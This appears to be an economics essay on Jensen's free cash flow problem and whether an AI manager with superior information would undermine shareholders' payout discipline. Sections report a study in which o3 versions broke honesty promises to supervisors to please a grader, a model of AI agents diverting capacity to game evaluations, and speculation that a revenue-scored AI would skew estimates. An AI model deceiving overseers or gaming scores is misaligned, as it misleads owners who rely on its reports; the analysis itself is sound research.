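# Who Judges Which Investments Are Worth Making When the Manager Knows More

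## Free cash flow and the judgement inside its definition

In 1986 the American economist Michael Jensen defined free cash flow as the cash a company has left after it has funded every project worth more than it costs. Jensen thought that managers tend to keep this cash and spend it badly, and that shareholders gain when something makes managers pay it out. The idea is now a standard part of corporate finance. But nobody can say how much free cash flow a company has without first judging its projects, and the manager, who would like to keep the money, is usually the person who knows most about them.

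The difficulty could get much worse if AI systems come to choose, propose and carry out a firm's investments. Suppose such a system knows far more about the projects than the owners do and can make a plausible case for almost any of them. If its figures show that every project is worth funding, then free cash flow is zero by those figures, and an order to pay all of it out produces no payment.

Early cases of AI management are small. The startup Skyfall AI has bought three businesses and runs them with a system called Steve-001. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that one had raised its monthly revenue by 127.7% and that another was still 3% below its level at purchase. According to Skyfall AI's own announcement, a human owner still sets the direction and makes the business-critical decisions, so large investment decisions remain with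 a person, at least officially.

### Why managers keep cash

*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) defined free cash flow as the cash flow left after a firm has funded all its projects with a positive net present value (NPV). A project's NPV is the value today of its expected future cash, discounted at the cost of capital, minus what the project costs. The cost of capital is the return owners could earn elsewhere at the same risk.

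Jensen expected managers to retain this cash because they gain from growth even when owners do not. A larger firm gives its manager more power by putting more resources under the manager's control. It also tends to bring higher pay. Jensen cited Kevin Murphy's finding that executives' pay rises with sales growth. Firms reward middle managers with promotions more than with yearly bonuses, and a growing firm can supply the new posts that promotions require. Retained cash also lets managers fund projects without asking investors for money, so they avoid investors' scrutiny and the chance that investors will refuse or charge a high price.

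Gordon Donaldson's study of twelve large American companies, which Jensen mentioned in a footnote, fits this account. Donaldson concluded that their managers were maximising "corporate wealth", meaning the purchasing power available to management, rather than the value of the firm to its shareholders.

Paying out free cash flow should stop managers from wasting it through inefficiency or from investing it at returns below the cost of capital, as Jensen believed oil companies had done with the proceeds of high oil prices. He favoured debt partly because a promise to lenders binds managers more tightly than a promised dividend.

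*Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity*, by DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz, estimates how much cash the 25 largest long-standing dividend payers of 2002 would have held if they had never paid dividends. They would have held $1.8 trillion, or 51% of total assets, instead of $160 billion, or 6%. Their managers would have controlled an extra $1.6 trillion without any better investments to put it in. This hypothetical calculation cannot show how much of the money managers would have wasted, but it gives an idea of how much dividends remove from their control.

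Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, points out that the free cash flow problem depends on a firm's growth opportunities as well as on the cash its existing assets generate. The oil companies would probably not have bought unrelated businesses if they had had valuable projects in oil and gas. Jensen himself made an exception for rapidly growing firms with large and highly profitable projects, since these have no free cash flow to pay out. The exception is reasonable, but a manager who wants to keep the cash can claim to have such projects.

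According to DeAngelo, Kahle and Skinner (2025), in *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, Jensen's analysis profoundly changed how financial economists see payout policy. Farre-Mensa, Michaely and Schmalz (2024), in *Financing Payouts*, found that 43% of the firms that make payouts also raise capital in the same year, and that outside finance, mostly debt, covers 31% of all the money paid out. Payouts are therefore not simply what remains after firms fund their good projects. One cannot infer a firm's free cash flow from its dividends, or conclude from a generous dividend that the firm has run out of good projects. The finding is also slightly at odds with the idea that managers want to keep all the cash, although a firm that borrows to pay its shareholders is doing roughly what Jensen recommended.

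### Net present value and the cost of capital

Money that arrives later is worth less than money today, because owners can invest what they have today. If owners can earn a return *r* each year at the same risk, an expected payment *C* that arrives after *t* years has a present value of *C*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. The NPV is the sum of the present values of all the payments, minus the initial cost.

If a project costs 100 today and returns 108 in a year, and the cost of capital is 10%, the present value of the return is 108/1.10, or about 98.2, so the NPV is about −1.8. An accountant would record a profit of 8, but the owners could have earned 10 by investing the money elsewhere. Investment that wastes owners' cash in Jensen's sense can therefore look profitable in the accounts.

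Two shortcuts help value the many projects that pay out over a long period. At a discount rate *r*, a payment of *C* every year for ever, starting a year from now, is worth *C*/*r*. If the payment grows at a steady rate *g* below *r*, it is worth *C*/(*r* − *g*). The second formula is very sensitive to *g*, because *g* is subtracted from *r* in the denominator.

Every input is an estimate of the future. In the textbook chapter *Capital Budgeting Applications and Pitfalls*, Welch warns that the cash flows must be expected ones, meaning averages over good and bad outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Managers often use the cash flows that a project promises if all goes well, or the most likely ones. The discount rate can also be wrong. Welch notes that when a firm holds a lot of cash and its scattered investors cannot force managers to return it, the managers may treat their cost of capital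 as lower than the market rate.

According to Stulz, Jensen remarked in 1993 that plenty of research explains how to compute NPVs but does not help anyone understand why firms fail to follow the NPV rule. A manager can fail to follow it in two ways. One manager calculates that a project has a negative NPV and funds it anyway. Another chooses slightly generous inputs, gets a positive NPV and funds the project, so an owner who inspects the spreadsheet will find no broken rule. An AI management with a large informational advantage would presumably act like the second manager.

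### The figure that companies publish

The free cash flow that companies publish is a different measure, usually calculated as operating cash flow minus capital spending. Deloitte's *Presentation of Free Cash Flow* reproduces guidance from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, who caution that this measure has no uniform definition. They also tell companies not to imply that it represents cash available for discretionary spending, since many firms have debt payments and other obligations that the formula leaves out.

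Companies calculate free cash flow in quite different ways. *Free Cash Flow Under the Microscope* (National Law Review, 2026) counted 238 cash flow measures reported by 205 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The companies made 562 adjustments to reach these measures, only 255 of them for capital spending and closely related items. The rest included adjustments for restructuring costs, acquisitions, taxes and lawsuits. A patient reader can sort out these differences, because companies have to show how they get from operating cash flow to the number they report.

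The gap between reported free cash flow and Jensen's is harder to close. The reported figure subtracts all capital spending, while Jensen's subtracts only the cost of projects worth more than they cost. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reported that Google's parent company had record capital spending of $51.4 billion and free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion, which on the usual formula implies operating cash flow of about $42.3 billion. Only Jensen's figure depends on whether those projects were worthwhile. If they all were, Alphabet had no free cash flow in his sense. If, purely for illustration, $20 billion went to projects worth less than their cost, the worthwhile projects required $31.4 billion, and Jensen's free cash flow was $10.9 billion, which Alphabet spent when it should have paid it out.

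### Three projects

A small example shows how much the estimates can matter. A firm has 100 million in cash, three possible projects and a 10% cost of capital. Amounts below are in millions.

Project A costs 40 and is worth 52. Everyone agrees about it.

Project B costs 30 and yields 2.7 a year. If the yield never grows, the project is worth 2.7/0.10, or 27, which is less than it costs. If the yield grows by 2% a year, the project is worth 2.7/0.08, or 33.75.

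Project C also costs 30. It will probably return nothing, but it has a small chance of a payoff with a present value of 480. At a 5% chance the project is worth 24, and at a 7% chance it is worth 33.6.

| Project | Cost | Value, cautious estimate | NPV | Value, hopeful estimate | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 52 | +12 | 52 | +12 |
| B | 30 | 27 (no growth) | −3 | 33.75 (2% growth) | +3.75 |
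| C | 30 | 24 (5% chance) | −6 | 33.6 (7% chance) | +3.6 |

On the cautious estimates, only Project A deserves funding, so free cash flow is 60. On the hopeful estimates, all three projects deserve funding and cost 100 in total, so free cash flow is zero. The accounting figures, including the firm's cash, its past earnings and the project costs, are the same in both cases.

The changes that produce this swing are small. Project B breaks even at growth of 1% a year and Project C at a 6.25% chance of success, and in each case the cautious and hopeful estimates fall just on either side of that point. A manager could defend any of these numbers without telling a lie that somebody might catch. Even with no growth, Project B is again worth 33.75 if the cost of capital is 8% instead of 10%. A manager of the kind Welch describes, who treats the firm's own cash as cheap, would approve it on that ground.

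Owners can also lose money by insisting on the cautious estimates. If those estimates are right and the firm funds everything, it puts 60 into projects worth 51, and the owners are 9 worse off than with a payout. If the hopeful estimates are right and the firm pays out the 60, the owners miss a gain of 7.35, because the projects would have been worth 67.35. The two losses are similar in size, so always refusing to fund the projects is not a safe substitute for knowing which estimates are right.

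As a rough defence against rosy forecasts, firms set a hurdle rate, the expected return that a project must offer before management approves it, above the cost of capital. Welch cites a 2019 survey by John Graham in which the typical margin was 4 to 5 percentage points. With a hurdle of 14.5%, Project B is worth only 21.6 even if its yield grows by 2% a year, and the firm turns it down. But a manager who knows the hurdle can adjust the forecast, and growth of a little over 5.5% a year would get Project B through. The hurdle still helps, because 5.5% growth for ever is a much bolder claim than 2% and owners would find it easier to attack.

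Project C is harder for owners to judge than Project B. They can compare a growth forecast with the record of similar businesses, but there may be no record for estimating the chance that a new kind of venture succeeds. Welch's chapter gives a similar example, a drug that has a 5% chance of working and would sell for $50 million if it did. Its expected sale value is $2.5 million, yet Welch predicts that the scientists will talk about the $50 million. An owner can correct that exaggeration by asking for the probability, but the scientists supply that too. Welch asks how anyone can evaluate a new drug when the only person who understands it is the scientist whose job depends on it.

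### From human managers to an AI management

Jensen expected managers to hoard cash for human motives, including pay and promotion. These two do not carry over directly to an AI system, which draws no salary and has no career to advance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the economic theory of delegation to AI agents, notes that they also do not respond to incentive pay, the usual remedy for conflicts between managers and owners.

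A conflict can still arise, because owners cannot write down everything they want and the agent pursues the objective they did write. The same work gives the example of an agent told to resolve customers' tickets quickly, which closes them unresolved. For investment, the obvious risk is a growth target. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) described Skyfall's plan to buy a company and put an AI in charge, with the stated goal of doubling the company's revenue. Revenue can double through projects that cost more than they are worth. An AI management with that goal would favour Projects B and C on the cautious estimates too, and would have much the same bias towards size that Jensen attributed to executives, without wanting anything for itself in the ordinary sense.

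*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) formally models such a conflict in firms whose owners delegate computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent values both the firm's profit and its score on an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. It diverts capacity to that task until the profit forgone on the last unit matches the gain in its score. Market prices restrain diversion somewhat. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, wages fall and useful work becomes more profitable at the margin, which gives each agent a reason to divert less. This restraint weakens if diversion also raises the risk of a general loss, because that loss would reduce profits but not the agent's score. Using parameter values that frontier AI models suggested, Pinter estimates fairly low diversion in the central case and much larger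 losses in adverse ones.

The owners in Pinter's model know what the agent wants, but they suffer because they cannot enforce how it uses the capacity. The worry about free cash flow is instead that owners may have full power to stop a project but no good reason to do so, because the only detailed estimate they have is the manager's, and it is favourable.

### The argument in steps

Set out as numbered premises, the argument runs as follows.

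1. How much free cash flow a firm has depends on a judgement of its projects.
2. The manager is far better placed than the owners to make that judgement.
3. The manager prefers to keep the cash.
4. The owners cannot refute the manager's estimates.

Therefore payout discipline, meaning any arrangement that makes managers hand cash to owners or lenders instead of reinvesting it, loses its force.

Premise 1 follows from Jensen's definition. The other premises are claims about the world, and each could be false while the rest are true. If premise 3 is false, for example, the manager wants what the owners want and, by premise 2, knows more, so the owners should be glad to let the manager decide. An AI management "prefers" to keep the cash, in the sense used here, if it regularly chooses reinvestment when payout would be better for the owners. It need not have feelings or ambition. Premise 4 requires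 more than ignorance on the owners' part, since owners who cannot value a drug or a data centre themselves may be able to hire someone who can, or find some way to test what the manager tells them.

The following sections test premises 2 to 4 and then the inference. The inference could fail even if all four premises hold, because owners need not believe an estimate just because they cannot show it is wrong, and some ways of getting cash out of a firm do not depend on anyone's estimate of its projects.

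## What the manager knows, and whether it would mislead

A manager and the owners can disagree about a project for three reasons that are easy to confuse. The manager may know something the owners don't, such as that a large customer has privately decided to leave. The manager may be better at interpreting facts they both have, as an engineer would be with technical test results. Or the manager may be sincerely wrong.

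Owners need to respond differently to each condition. If they lack facts, they can ask for them, but they need some way to check the answers. If they can't interpret the facts, they can hire someone who can. Sincere error is harder to notice, because a manager who believes a bad estimate will defend it as confidently as a good one. Premise 2 of the argument, that the manager is far better placed to judge projects, holds only if the manager really does have better facts or interpret them better, and an owner can't tell this from the manager's confidence alone.

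### When a better-informed manager should have spare cash

The fact that a manager knows much more than investors is not by itself a reason to pay out cash. Myers and Majluf (1984), in *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information*, analysed a manager who knows more than investors and acts entirely for the existing shareholders, and concluded that the firm is better off with spare cash.

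In their example, a firm's existing business is worth either 150 or 50, with equal chances. The firm also has a project that costs 100 and has an NPV of 20 if the business is worth 150, or 10 if the business is worth 50. The manager finds out which case holds before deciding whether to invest, but investors do not. The firm has no cash, so it must raise 100 by selling new shares to fund the project.

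Suppose investors expect the firm to sell shares in both cases. They value the existing shares at 115, the average of 170 and 60, and the buyers of the new shares get 100/215 of the firm. If the business is the valuable one, the whole firm is worth 270 after the investment, and the existing shareholders' part is worth about 144.4, less than the 150 they would have if the firm did nothing. A loyal manager therefore skips a project that is worth 20 more than it costs, because selling underpriced shares would give away more than the project brings in. Investors can work this out, so they conclude that any firm selling shares has the poor business, and they price the existing shares at 60.

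With 100 in the bank, the firm takes the project in both cases. The average value of its business and project is then 115 instead of 105, so having the cash available is worth 10 to the shareholders. The problem mostly affects projects of middling quality. If the project's NPV in the good case were 100 instead of 20, the manager would sell underpriced shares and go ahead anyway.

The result depends on the assumption that existing shareholders keep their shares whatever the firm does. If they instead trade in response to what the firm's decisions reveal, spare cash has no effect on investment. Myers and Majluf admitted that they had no compelling theoretical reason to prefer the first assumption. They favoured it because it explains why share prices fall, on average, when firms announce new share issues.

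Suppose, for illustration, that Jensen's manager spends the same 100 on a project worth only 75, so that holding the cash costs the owners 25. If the owners cannot tell which manager they have, and take the gain of 10 and the loss of 25 as fixed, they should leave the cash in the firm only if the chance of a loyal manager is above 25/35, or about 71%. A wider informational gap could increase both the gain and the loss, since it makes shares harder to price and bad projects harder to spot. The owners therefore cannot use Premise 2 to choose between the two policies until they know something about the manager's motives.

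Myers and Majluf also considered why the manager does not just tell investors the truth. A manager who announces great prospects but keeps the details secret would want to say the same if prospects were poor, so the announcement carries no information. Investors need details they can verify, but those may be what the firm's competitors want to know. Even full disclosure might not be enough. Managers learn through their work what their organisation can and cannot do, and Myers and Majluf thought an equally intelligent outsider would probably fail to match this knowledge.

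### Whether managers want to invest too much

Jensen's reasons for expecting managers to overinvest are plausible, but there are also reasons to expect them to underinvest. A new factory or product line brings work for whoever oversees it, and a manager who dislikes the work may turn down good projects.

Aggarwal and Samwick (2003), in *Empire-Builders and Shirkers*, built a model that allows for both kinds of manager. Let *m* be the amount of investment that is best for owners, and let α be the manager's share of each extra dollar of profit, mostly through shares and options. The manager also gets a private benefit *B* from each dollar invested. *B* is positive for an empire-builder and negative for someone who finds investment a burden. The manager then chooses to invest

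*I* = *m* + (*B*/α)*m*.

Suppose *m* is 100 and the manager receives 5 cents of each extra dollar of profit. A private benefit of 1 cent per dollar invested raises investment to 120, while a private cost of 1 cent lowers it to 80. If the manager's share of profit doubles to 10 cents, investment falls to 110 with the private benefit and rises to 90 with the private cost. Profit rises in both cases because investment gets closer to 100.

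Profit alone therefore cannot show which kind of manager a firm has. Earlier researchers had found that, over part of the range of ownership, firms performed worse as managers owned more of them, and took this as evidence of overinvestment. Aggarwal and Samwick showed that a model of managers who are reluctant to invest can produce the same pattern, if firms give larger stakes to the more reluctant ones. Telling the two apart requires looking at investment as well. If investment and performance rise together as incentives get stronger, managers were probably investing too little.

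They found this in data on the five best-paid executives at large, medium and small listed American companies from 1993 to 2001. The result held after they controlled for debt, dividends, firm size and fixed differences between firms. They concluded that overinvestment was not prominent in these companies.

But the evidence is mixed. Hennessy and Levy reached the opposite conclusion in 2002. They treated whether the chief executive had founded the firm as a sign of a taste for empire-building. Aggarwal and Samwick replied that this work covered only 808 observations, against their own 12,896, and did not examine firm performance. They also mentioned Steven Kaplan's study of 76 management buyouts, after which capital spending fell and profitability rose, as Jensen would have predicted. Even if a result holds on average across many firms, there could still be serious waste at cash-rich firms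 with poor opportunities, the firms that worried Jensen most. Premise 3 looks doubtful as a general claim about human managers, but it may well be true of some of them.

This offers little comfort when the manager is an AI. The reluctant managers in the model avoid investment because overseeing it is tiring. An AI system that can run more copies of itself to oversee a new plant has no obvious equivalent of that fatigue, so if its objective gives any weight to size, little may offset that weight.

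### Loyal managers who are wrong

Owners could safely leave everything to a manager who shared their goals and really did know better. But a loyal manager who overestimates the firm can still waste its cash.

Heaton (2019), in *Managerial optimism*, argued that optimism explains two habits that otherwise seem to need incompatible theories. One is overinvestment, which Jensen attributed to disloyal managers. The other is a preference for the firm's own cash over outside funding, and for debt over new shares, which Myers and Majluf explained with a loyal manager. In Heaton's 2002 model, managers are loyal but too optimistic about their firms. They overvalue projects and think the market undervalues the firm's shares.

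Suppose the market correctly values a firm's existing business at 100, but the manager sincerely believes it is worth 120. A new project costs 30 and is worth 24, but the manager thinks it is worth 33.6. If the firm has 30 in spare cash, the manager funds the project and the owners lose 6.

Now suppose the firm has no spare cash but finds a project that costs 30 and that everyone agrees is worth 33.6. The market will value the firm at 133.6 after the investment, so investors who buy 30 of new shares will receive about 22.5% of it. The manager thinks the whole firm will be worth 153.6, which would leave the existing shareholders with about 119.1, less than the 120 the manager thinks they already have. The manager therefore rejects the project, and the owners miss a gain of 3.6. Taking away an optimistic manager's cash prevents bad investments but can also prevent good ones.

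Some evidence supports this account. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate studied chief executives of large American companies, classing as overconfident those who persistently failed to reduce their personal exposure to their own company's risk. Investment by these executives rose and fell more with the firm's cash flow, especially at firms that depended on selling shares for finance. The measure is useful because an executive who only pretended to believe in the company would have good reason to sell.

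Better incentives do not solve this problem, because a larger stake gives the manager a stronger reason to act on an estimate without making the estimate more accurate. In Aggarwal and Samwick's formula, a manager with no private benefit or cost has *B* equal to zero, so the second term disappears and α no longer matters. If this manager believes that the best amount to invest is 120 when it is really 100, the firm invests 120 whether the manager owns 1% of it or half.

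This also changes what premise 3 has to mean. A manager who regularly overestimates projects will choose reinvestment when payout would be better, and will recommend it in good faith, so the argument doesn't need a manager who knowingly prefers wasteful investment.

### How well AI systems predict

Public forecasting contests suggest that the best AI systems have improved very quickly and are now about as good as the best people. Premise 2 would be easy to grant if AI systems already judged the future much better than any person.

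*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

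The near tie applies more to teams than to single forecasters. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so the choice of bots also matters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another test, against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores dated from July 2024 and came from superforecasters who worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. This criticism is fair, but it does not apply to the Metaculus contest, where people and bots competed in the same season.

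A model that ties with professional forecasters already has a large advantage over most owners. This advantage is in interpretation, though, and owners could reduce it by renting a similar model. The contests provide little evidence about command of detail. Typical questions in the spring 2026 round were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. Neither the bots nor their human rivals could consult Tesla's internal order book.

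An AI managing a firm could read all of the firm's order book, contracts, maintenance logs and staff messages, which no board member has time to do. This advantage comes from the system's position inside the firm, so it would exist even if the system were a mediocre forecaster. Owners who rented an equally skilled model would still be at a disadvantage until that model could see the same records.

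### How well AI systems choose what to try

Besides predicting events, an investment manager has to decide which possibilities are worth spending money on, see what happens, and decide what to try next. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested something close to this in AI research, where the scarce resource is computing time.

The researchers wrote eight research tasks, with topics such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The AI system under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while another AI system, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. This kept programming skill from deciding the outcome. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor and 120 hours in total. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same limits and with the same coding system.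 They used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, needing less than half the computing time to reach a comparable result. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including salary. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, doubled more slowly, about every 14.6 months.

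This is stronger evidence for premise 2 than a tie in forecasting, because the system had to spend a budget well and was compared with the best of several specialists. But the tasks were easier to judge than most investments, because the systems received a quick and accurate score after each attempt. A firm may wait years to learn whether a factory was worth building.

Jaffe and Sherburn tried to measure how much this mattered by withholding the scoring method on four of the tasks. The efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human standard, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts had the scores available, so the lower figures probably understate how the models would compare with people who also lacked them. Still, the results suggest that some of the advantage depends on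 clear feedback, which owners cannot usually provide.

The benchmark also leaves out the choice of which problems are worth working on. That is often a firm's most important investment decision.

One weakness could matter a lot for capital budgeting. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, and was more likely to treat a lucky result as a real improvement.

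A manager who makes this mistake will be too optimistic even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten projects each have a true NPV of zero, and the manager's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. On average, the best-looking project will appear to have an NPV of about 7.7. With 1,000 such projects, that figure rises to about 16.2, though the true NPV is still zero. An AI management could examine far more projects than a human one, so it would need to mark down its most attractive estimates more heavily. Otherwise, examining more projects would make its recommendations look better and disappoint the owners more.

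### What an AI management would be after

Whether an AI management would steer owners towards bad investments depends on its motives as well as its abilities. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that human managers bring their own values to the job, whereas an AI agent has only the objectives that people program into it. Conflict with the owners arises because nobody can write down an objective completely and correctly. LaCroix adds that a gap in information can cause trouble even when the objective is right, much as Heaton's loyal manager can do harm.

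This view usefully corrects the idea that an AI must crave power before it can misuse money. But it makes the system's goals sound closer to the written objective than they may be. Developers train current AI systems by rewarding some outputs over others, and the goals a system learns this way can differ from both what its developers wrote down and what they wanted.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for one such difference in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They asked whether a model does what its users and developers want or what its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, would score highly. These are usually the same, so ordinary behaviour isn't enough to tell which one the model follows.

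The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents in which a grader and OpenAI's leadership had conflicting preferences. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor.

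They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The researchers also used 14 coding evaluations to test whose preferences the model followed on harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The model's tendency to side with the grader again rose on average during training, though not equally in all 14.

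The experiments show that training can make a system's honesty depend heavily on what it expects to be scored on, and that more training of the same kind can strengthen this dependence. They do not show that a finished product managing a company would deceive its owners, because these versions of o3 had received no safety training and the experiments covered only coding tasks. Reading the system's reasoning would not be a complete safeguard, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without putting them into words, as Højmark and colleagues note.

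A growth target, such as Skyfall's goal of doubling revenue, can give an AI management Jensen's bias towards size even if the AI has no wish for power. The bias can be as strong as a human empire-builder's. Suppose the owners score an AI management on profit plus 20 cents for every dollar it invests, perhaps because they see investment as a sign of growth. Under Aggarwal and Samwick's profit function, the system gets its highest score by investing 1.2*m*, or 120 when 100 would be best. The human manager who received 5 cents of each dollar of profit and a private benefit of 1 cent per dollar invested chose the same amount.

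Targets based on revenue can be worse, because they may leave out profit. If a firm pays 60 for a business that is worth 45 and has revenue of 50, the owners lose 15 but revenue rises by 50. Paying the 60 out to the owners instead would add nothing to revenue. It would also leave the system with less to spend on later acquisitions, so a system that planned ahead would have a reason to argue against payouts in general. If the owners' approval depended on its estimates, it would also have a reason to make those estimates favourable.

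In Jensen's theory managers always favour size, whereas an AI management of this kind favours whatever it believes will raise its score. If owners scored it on dividends, it might pay out cash that should have gone into good projects. Scoring it on the value its investments add would be better, but until the results arrive that value is an estimate, and the AI management supplies the estimate. How AI systems have handled real budgets belongs with the evidence on judging investments by their results.

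## The right to approve and the power to decide

Owners who cannot refute a manager's estimates can still refuse to fund the projects. Payout discipline fails in the way the argument describes only if owners approve investments they cannot assess. It isn't obvious why they would, since people often keep their money out of investments they don't understand.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why approval can be the sensible choice. It distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to make or reverse a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over the outcome. A board that may overrule its chief executive has formal authority, but if it approves every proposal because the chief executive knows more, the chief executive has real authority. This split can occur at several levels of one company. Shareholders have limited control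 over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve their own divisions' projects without much thought.

### Why an uninformed board says yes

In the model, a principal, here the board, holds the right to decide, and an agent, here the manager, looks for projects. They have at least three possible projects, which look identical at first, and can carry out one or none. Each project brings the board a profit and the manager a private benefit, such as perks or better career prospects. Doing nothing brings both zero. Some projects would be very bad for the board and some for the manager, so neither wants to choose blindly.

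The letters in the model have different meanings from those in Aggarwal and Samwick's formula:

- *B* is the board's profit from the project it would like best.
- α is the congruence of interests. If the manager's favourite project goes ahead, the board expects a profit of α*B*. In the simplest version only two projects are worth considering, and α is the chance that both sides prefer the same one.
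- *E* is the chance that the board learns what the projects are worth.
- *e* is the chance that the manager learns this.
- *g*(*E*) is the board's cost of learning, which rises faster and faster as *E* approaches 1.

Each side learns either the payoffs of every project or nothing. If the board is informed, it picks its own favourite and earns *B*, whatever the manager recommends. If only the manager is informed, he recommends his own favourite. The board approves it because approval earns α*B* on average, while turning it down earns zero and picking another project at random risks a disaster. If neither side is informed, the manager admits that he doesn't know the payoffs, and no project goes ahead.

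The board's expected payoff is therefore

*E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B* − *g*(*E*).

Suppose that *B* is 100, α is 0.4 and *e* is 0.9. A board with a 0.5 chance of being informed expects 50 from the cases it understands and 18 from the cases it leaves to the manager, for a total of 68 before the cost of learning. If its chance of being informed falls to 0.05, the two amounts become 5 and 34.2, for a total of 39.2. The manager really decides whenever he is informed and the board is not. This happens in 45% of cases at first and 85.5% after the change, although the board's legal powers stay the same.

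The board earns 39.2 by approving projects it does not understand, and would earn only 5 if it refused them all. But its right to refuse has lost most of its value. Suppose the board gave up that right, so that an informed manager always got his favourite project and an uninformed one followed the board's advice. With the same chances of learning, the board's earnings would fall by 27, from 68 to 41, if it were informed half the time (*E* = 0.5), but by only 2.7, from 39.2 to 36.5, if it were hardly ever informed (*E* = 0.05).

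A better-informed manager also gives the board less reason to learn the payoffs itself. The board's gain from raising *E* is (1 − *e*α)·*B*, so in the example each extra percentage point is worth 0.64, and would be worth 0.60 if the manager always knew the payoffs. An AI management might lower *E* further by proposing projects that take people more effort to understand.

High congruence can make up for a lot of ignorance. A board informed only 5% of the time would expect 73.4 if α were 0.8, which is more than the 68 it expects when it is informed half the time and α is 0.4. Owners of a firm managed by an AI might therefore gain more from improving the AI's objective than from studying its proposals, if they know how to improve it.

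Aghion and Tirole also saw an advantage in a board that knows little. Close oversight discourages initiative, because a manager who expects the board to overrule him has less reason to investigate projects. This advantage is probably smaller with an AI management, because its investigations take computing time and it doesn't need the prospect of getting its way to do them. Owners able to watch it closely would therefore lose less by doing so.

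### When the board should refuse

All of this depends on α being positive. Aghion and Tirole assumed that the manager's favourite project never leaves the board worse off than doing nothing. In Jensen's problem, doing nothing means paying out the cash, and a negative-NPV project is worse than that. So the assumption that makes approval sensible is close to the one Jensen disputed. If a manager's proposals lose money for the owners on average, a board that can't tell the good ones from the bad should refuse them all.

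This choice can matter much more when there are many proposals. Aghion and Tirole mentioned the conglomerates of the 1960s, whose headquarters were responsible for more businesses than they could understand. An AI management could produce far more proposals. Suppose a board can properly investigate five proposals a year, and the manager submits either ten or a hundred. Each is a separate opportunity with the numbers used above, and the firm has enough cash for all of them. The table gives the board's expected total before subtracting the cost of learning.

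| Board's policy on proposals it has not understood | 10 proposals (*E* = 0.5) | 100 proposals (*E* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, when α is 0.4 | 680 | 3,920 |
| Approve, when α is −0.2 | 410 | −1,210 |
| Refuse | 500 | 500 |

With a reasonably congruent manager, the owners gain from the large number of proposals even though they control a smaller share of the decisions. If α is slightly negative, the same proposals turn a profit into a large loss. Refusing every proposal the board has not understood yields 500 in every case, which is safe but gives up most of what a good manager could offer.

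The board doesn't observe α, so it has to estimate its value. The earlier example of Projects B and C shows how confident it needs to be before approving. Funding both projects gains the owners 7.35 million if the hopeful estimates are right and loses them 9 million if the cautious ones are. If these are the only possibilities, the owners should approve only if they think the hopeful estimates have a better than 55% chance of being right. An owner who finds the two sets of estimates equally believable should take the cash. Under Premise 4, owners cannot refute the manager's figures, but they can still give those figures less than a 55% chance of being right.

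Another assumption of the model may fail when the manager is an AI. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed manager admits ignorance because a badly chosen project could hurt him too. A system scored on revenue or on the amount it invests may lose nothing from a bad project, so it has a reason to recommend something even when it has learned very little. The board then can't treat a recommendation as evidence that anyone has done the research.

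The right to refuse can also help the principal get information. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole add a project that would lose the principal money, and they allow the agent to show her evidence that she can check. She can then refuse to approve a proposal until the agent proves it is not the loss-making one. She still may not get her favourite project, but she avoids the worst one. If she cannot check what the agent tells her, demanding proof achieves nothing.

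### What the manager explains, and when

A manager often has background knowledge that would help the board understand the projects. Aghion and Tirole asked when he would share it. If the board becomes informed, it picks its own favourite project, which gives the manager on average a fraction β of the benefit he would get from his own favourite. If the board stays ignorant, he gets the whole benefit whenever he is informed, which happens with probability *e*. He therefore shares his knowledge only if β is greater than *e*.

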